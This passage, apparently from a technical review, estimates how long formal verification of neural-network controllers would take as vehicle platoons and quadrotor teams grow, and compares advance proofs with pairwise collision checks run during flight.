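The figures of ten agents, 1,000 neurons and 50 steps come from three different papers, and they don't imply that a system combining all three is close to being verifiable. In the five-vehicle platoon of Gates and colleagues, splitting the analysis reduced the time from hours to seconds because each program contained 30 neurons instead of 150. If each vehicle had a network of 150 neurons, the split analysis would probably also take around 11 hours, and such a network is still smaller than the one in the quadrotor benchmark.

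Adding a second drone to the quadrotor benchmark would be harder still. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces to verify one drone. If the second drone needed equally fine splitting and the two reacted to each other, the verifier would have to analyze every pair of pieces, about a million in total. If each pair took as long on average as a single piece did, the analysis would take 41 days instead of 58 minutes. It would probably take longer, because each pair would involve two networks and 24 state variables. Symmetry could reduce the number of pairs, but the verifier couldn't fully exploit it in this benchmark because each drone has to reach a fixed altitude.

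A horizon in steps can also be misleading because step lengths differ. Fifty steps are 5 seconds of flight for the competition's quadrotor, which updates its command every 0.1 seconds, but only 0.2 seconds for the policy in *CrazyMARL*, which runs 250 times a second. A one-minute flight under that policy takes 15,000 steps.

### Compared with a real swarm

Phillips and colleagues flew eight quadrotors together outdoors, without neural policies. Eight quadrotors would have 96 state variables in the competition's model, and 28 pairs that could collide. No result in the table proves that eight drones with neural policies and realistic flight dynamics avoid each other, even for a few seconds. The nine-car shield comes closest in number of agents, but each car only controls its distance along a single lane.

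Pairwise checks during flight scale better than proofs computed in advance. The online test by Dong and colleagues takes at most 1.6 milliseconds per pair on average, whatever the size of the team. One computer checking pairs in sequence could therefore handle at most 11 agents within a control step of 0.1 seconds. For 100 drones, which form 4,950 pairs, one round would take about 8 seconds. Computing the danger zones beforehand would take 18 days at 322 seconds per pair, or longer if the larger team made each pair harder to analyse. Using more computers in parallel would shorten both times.
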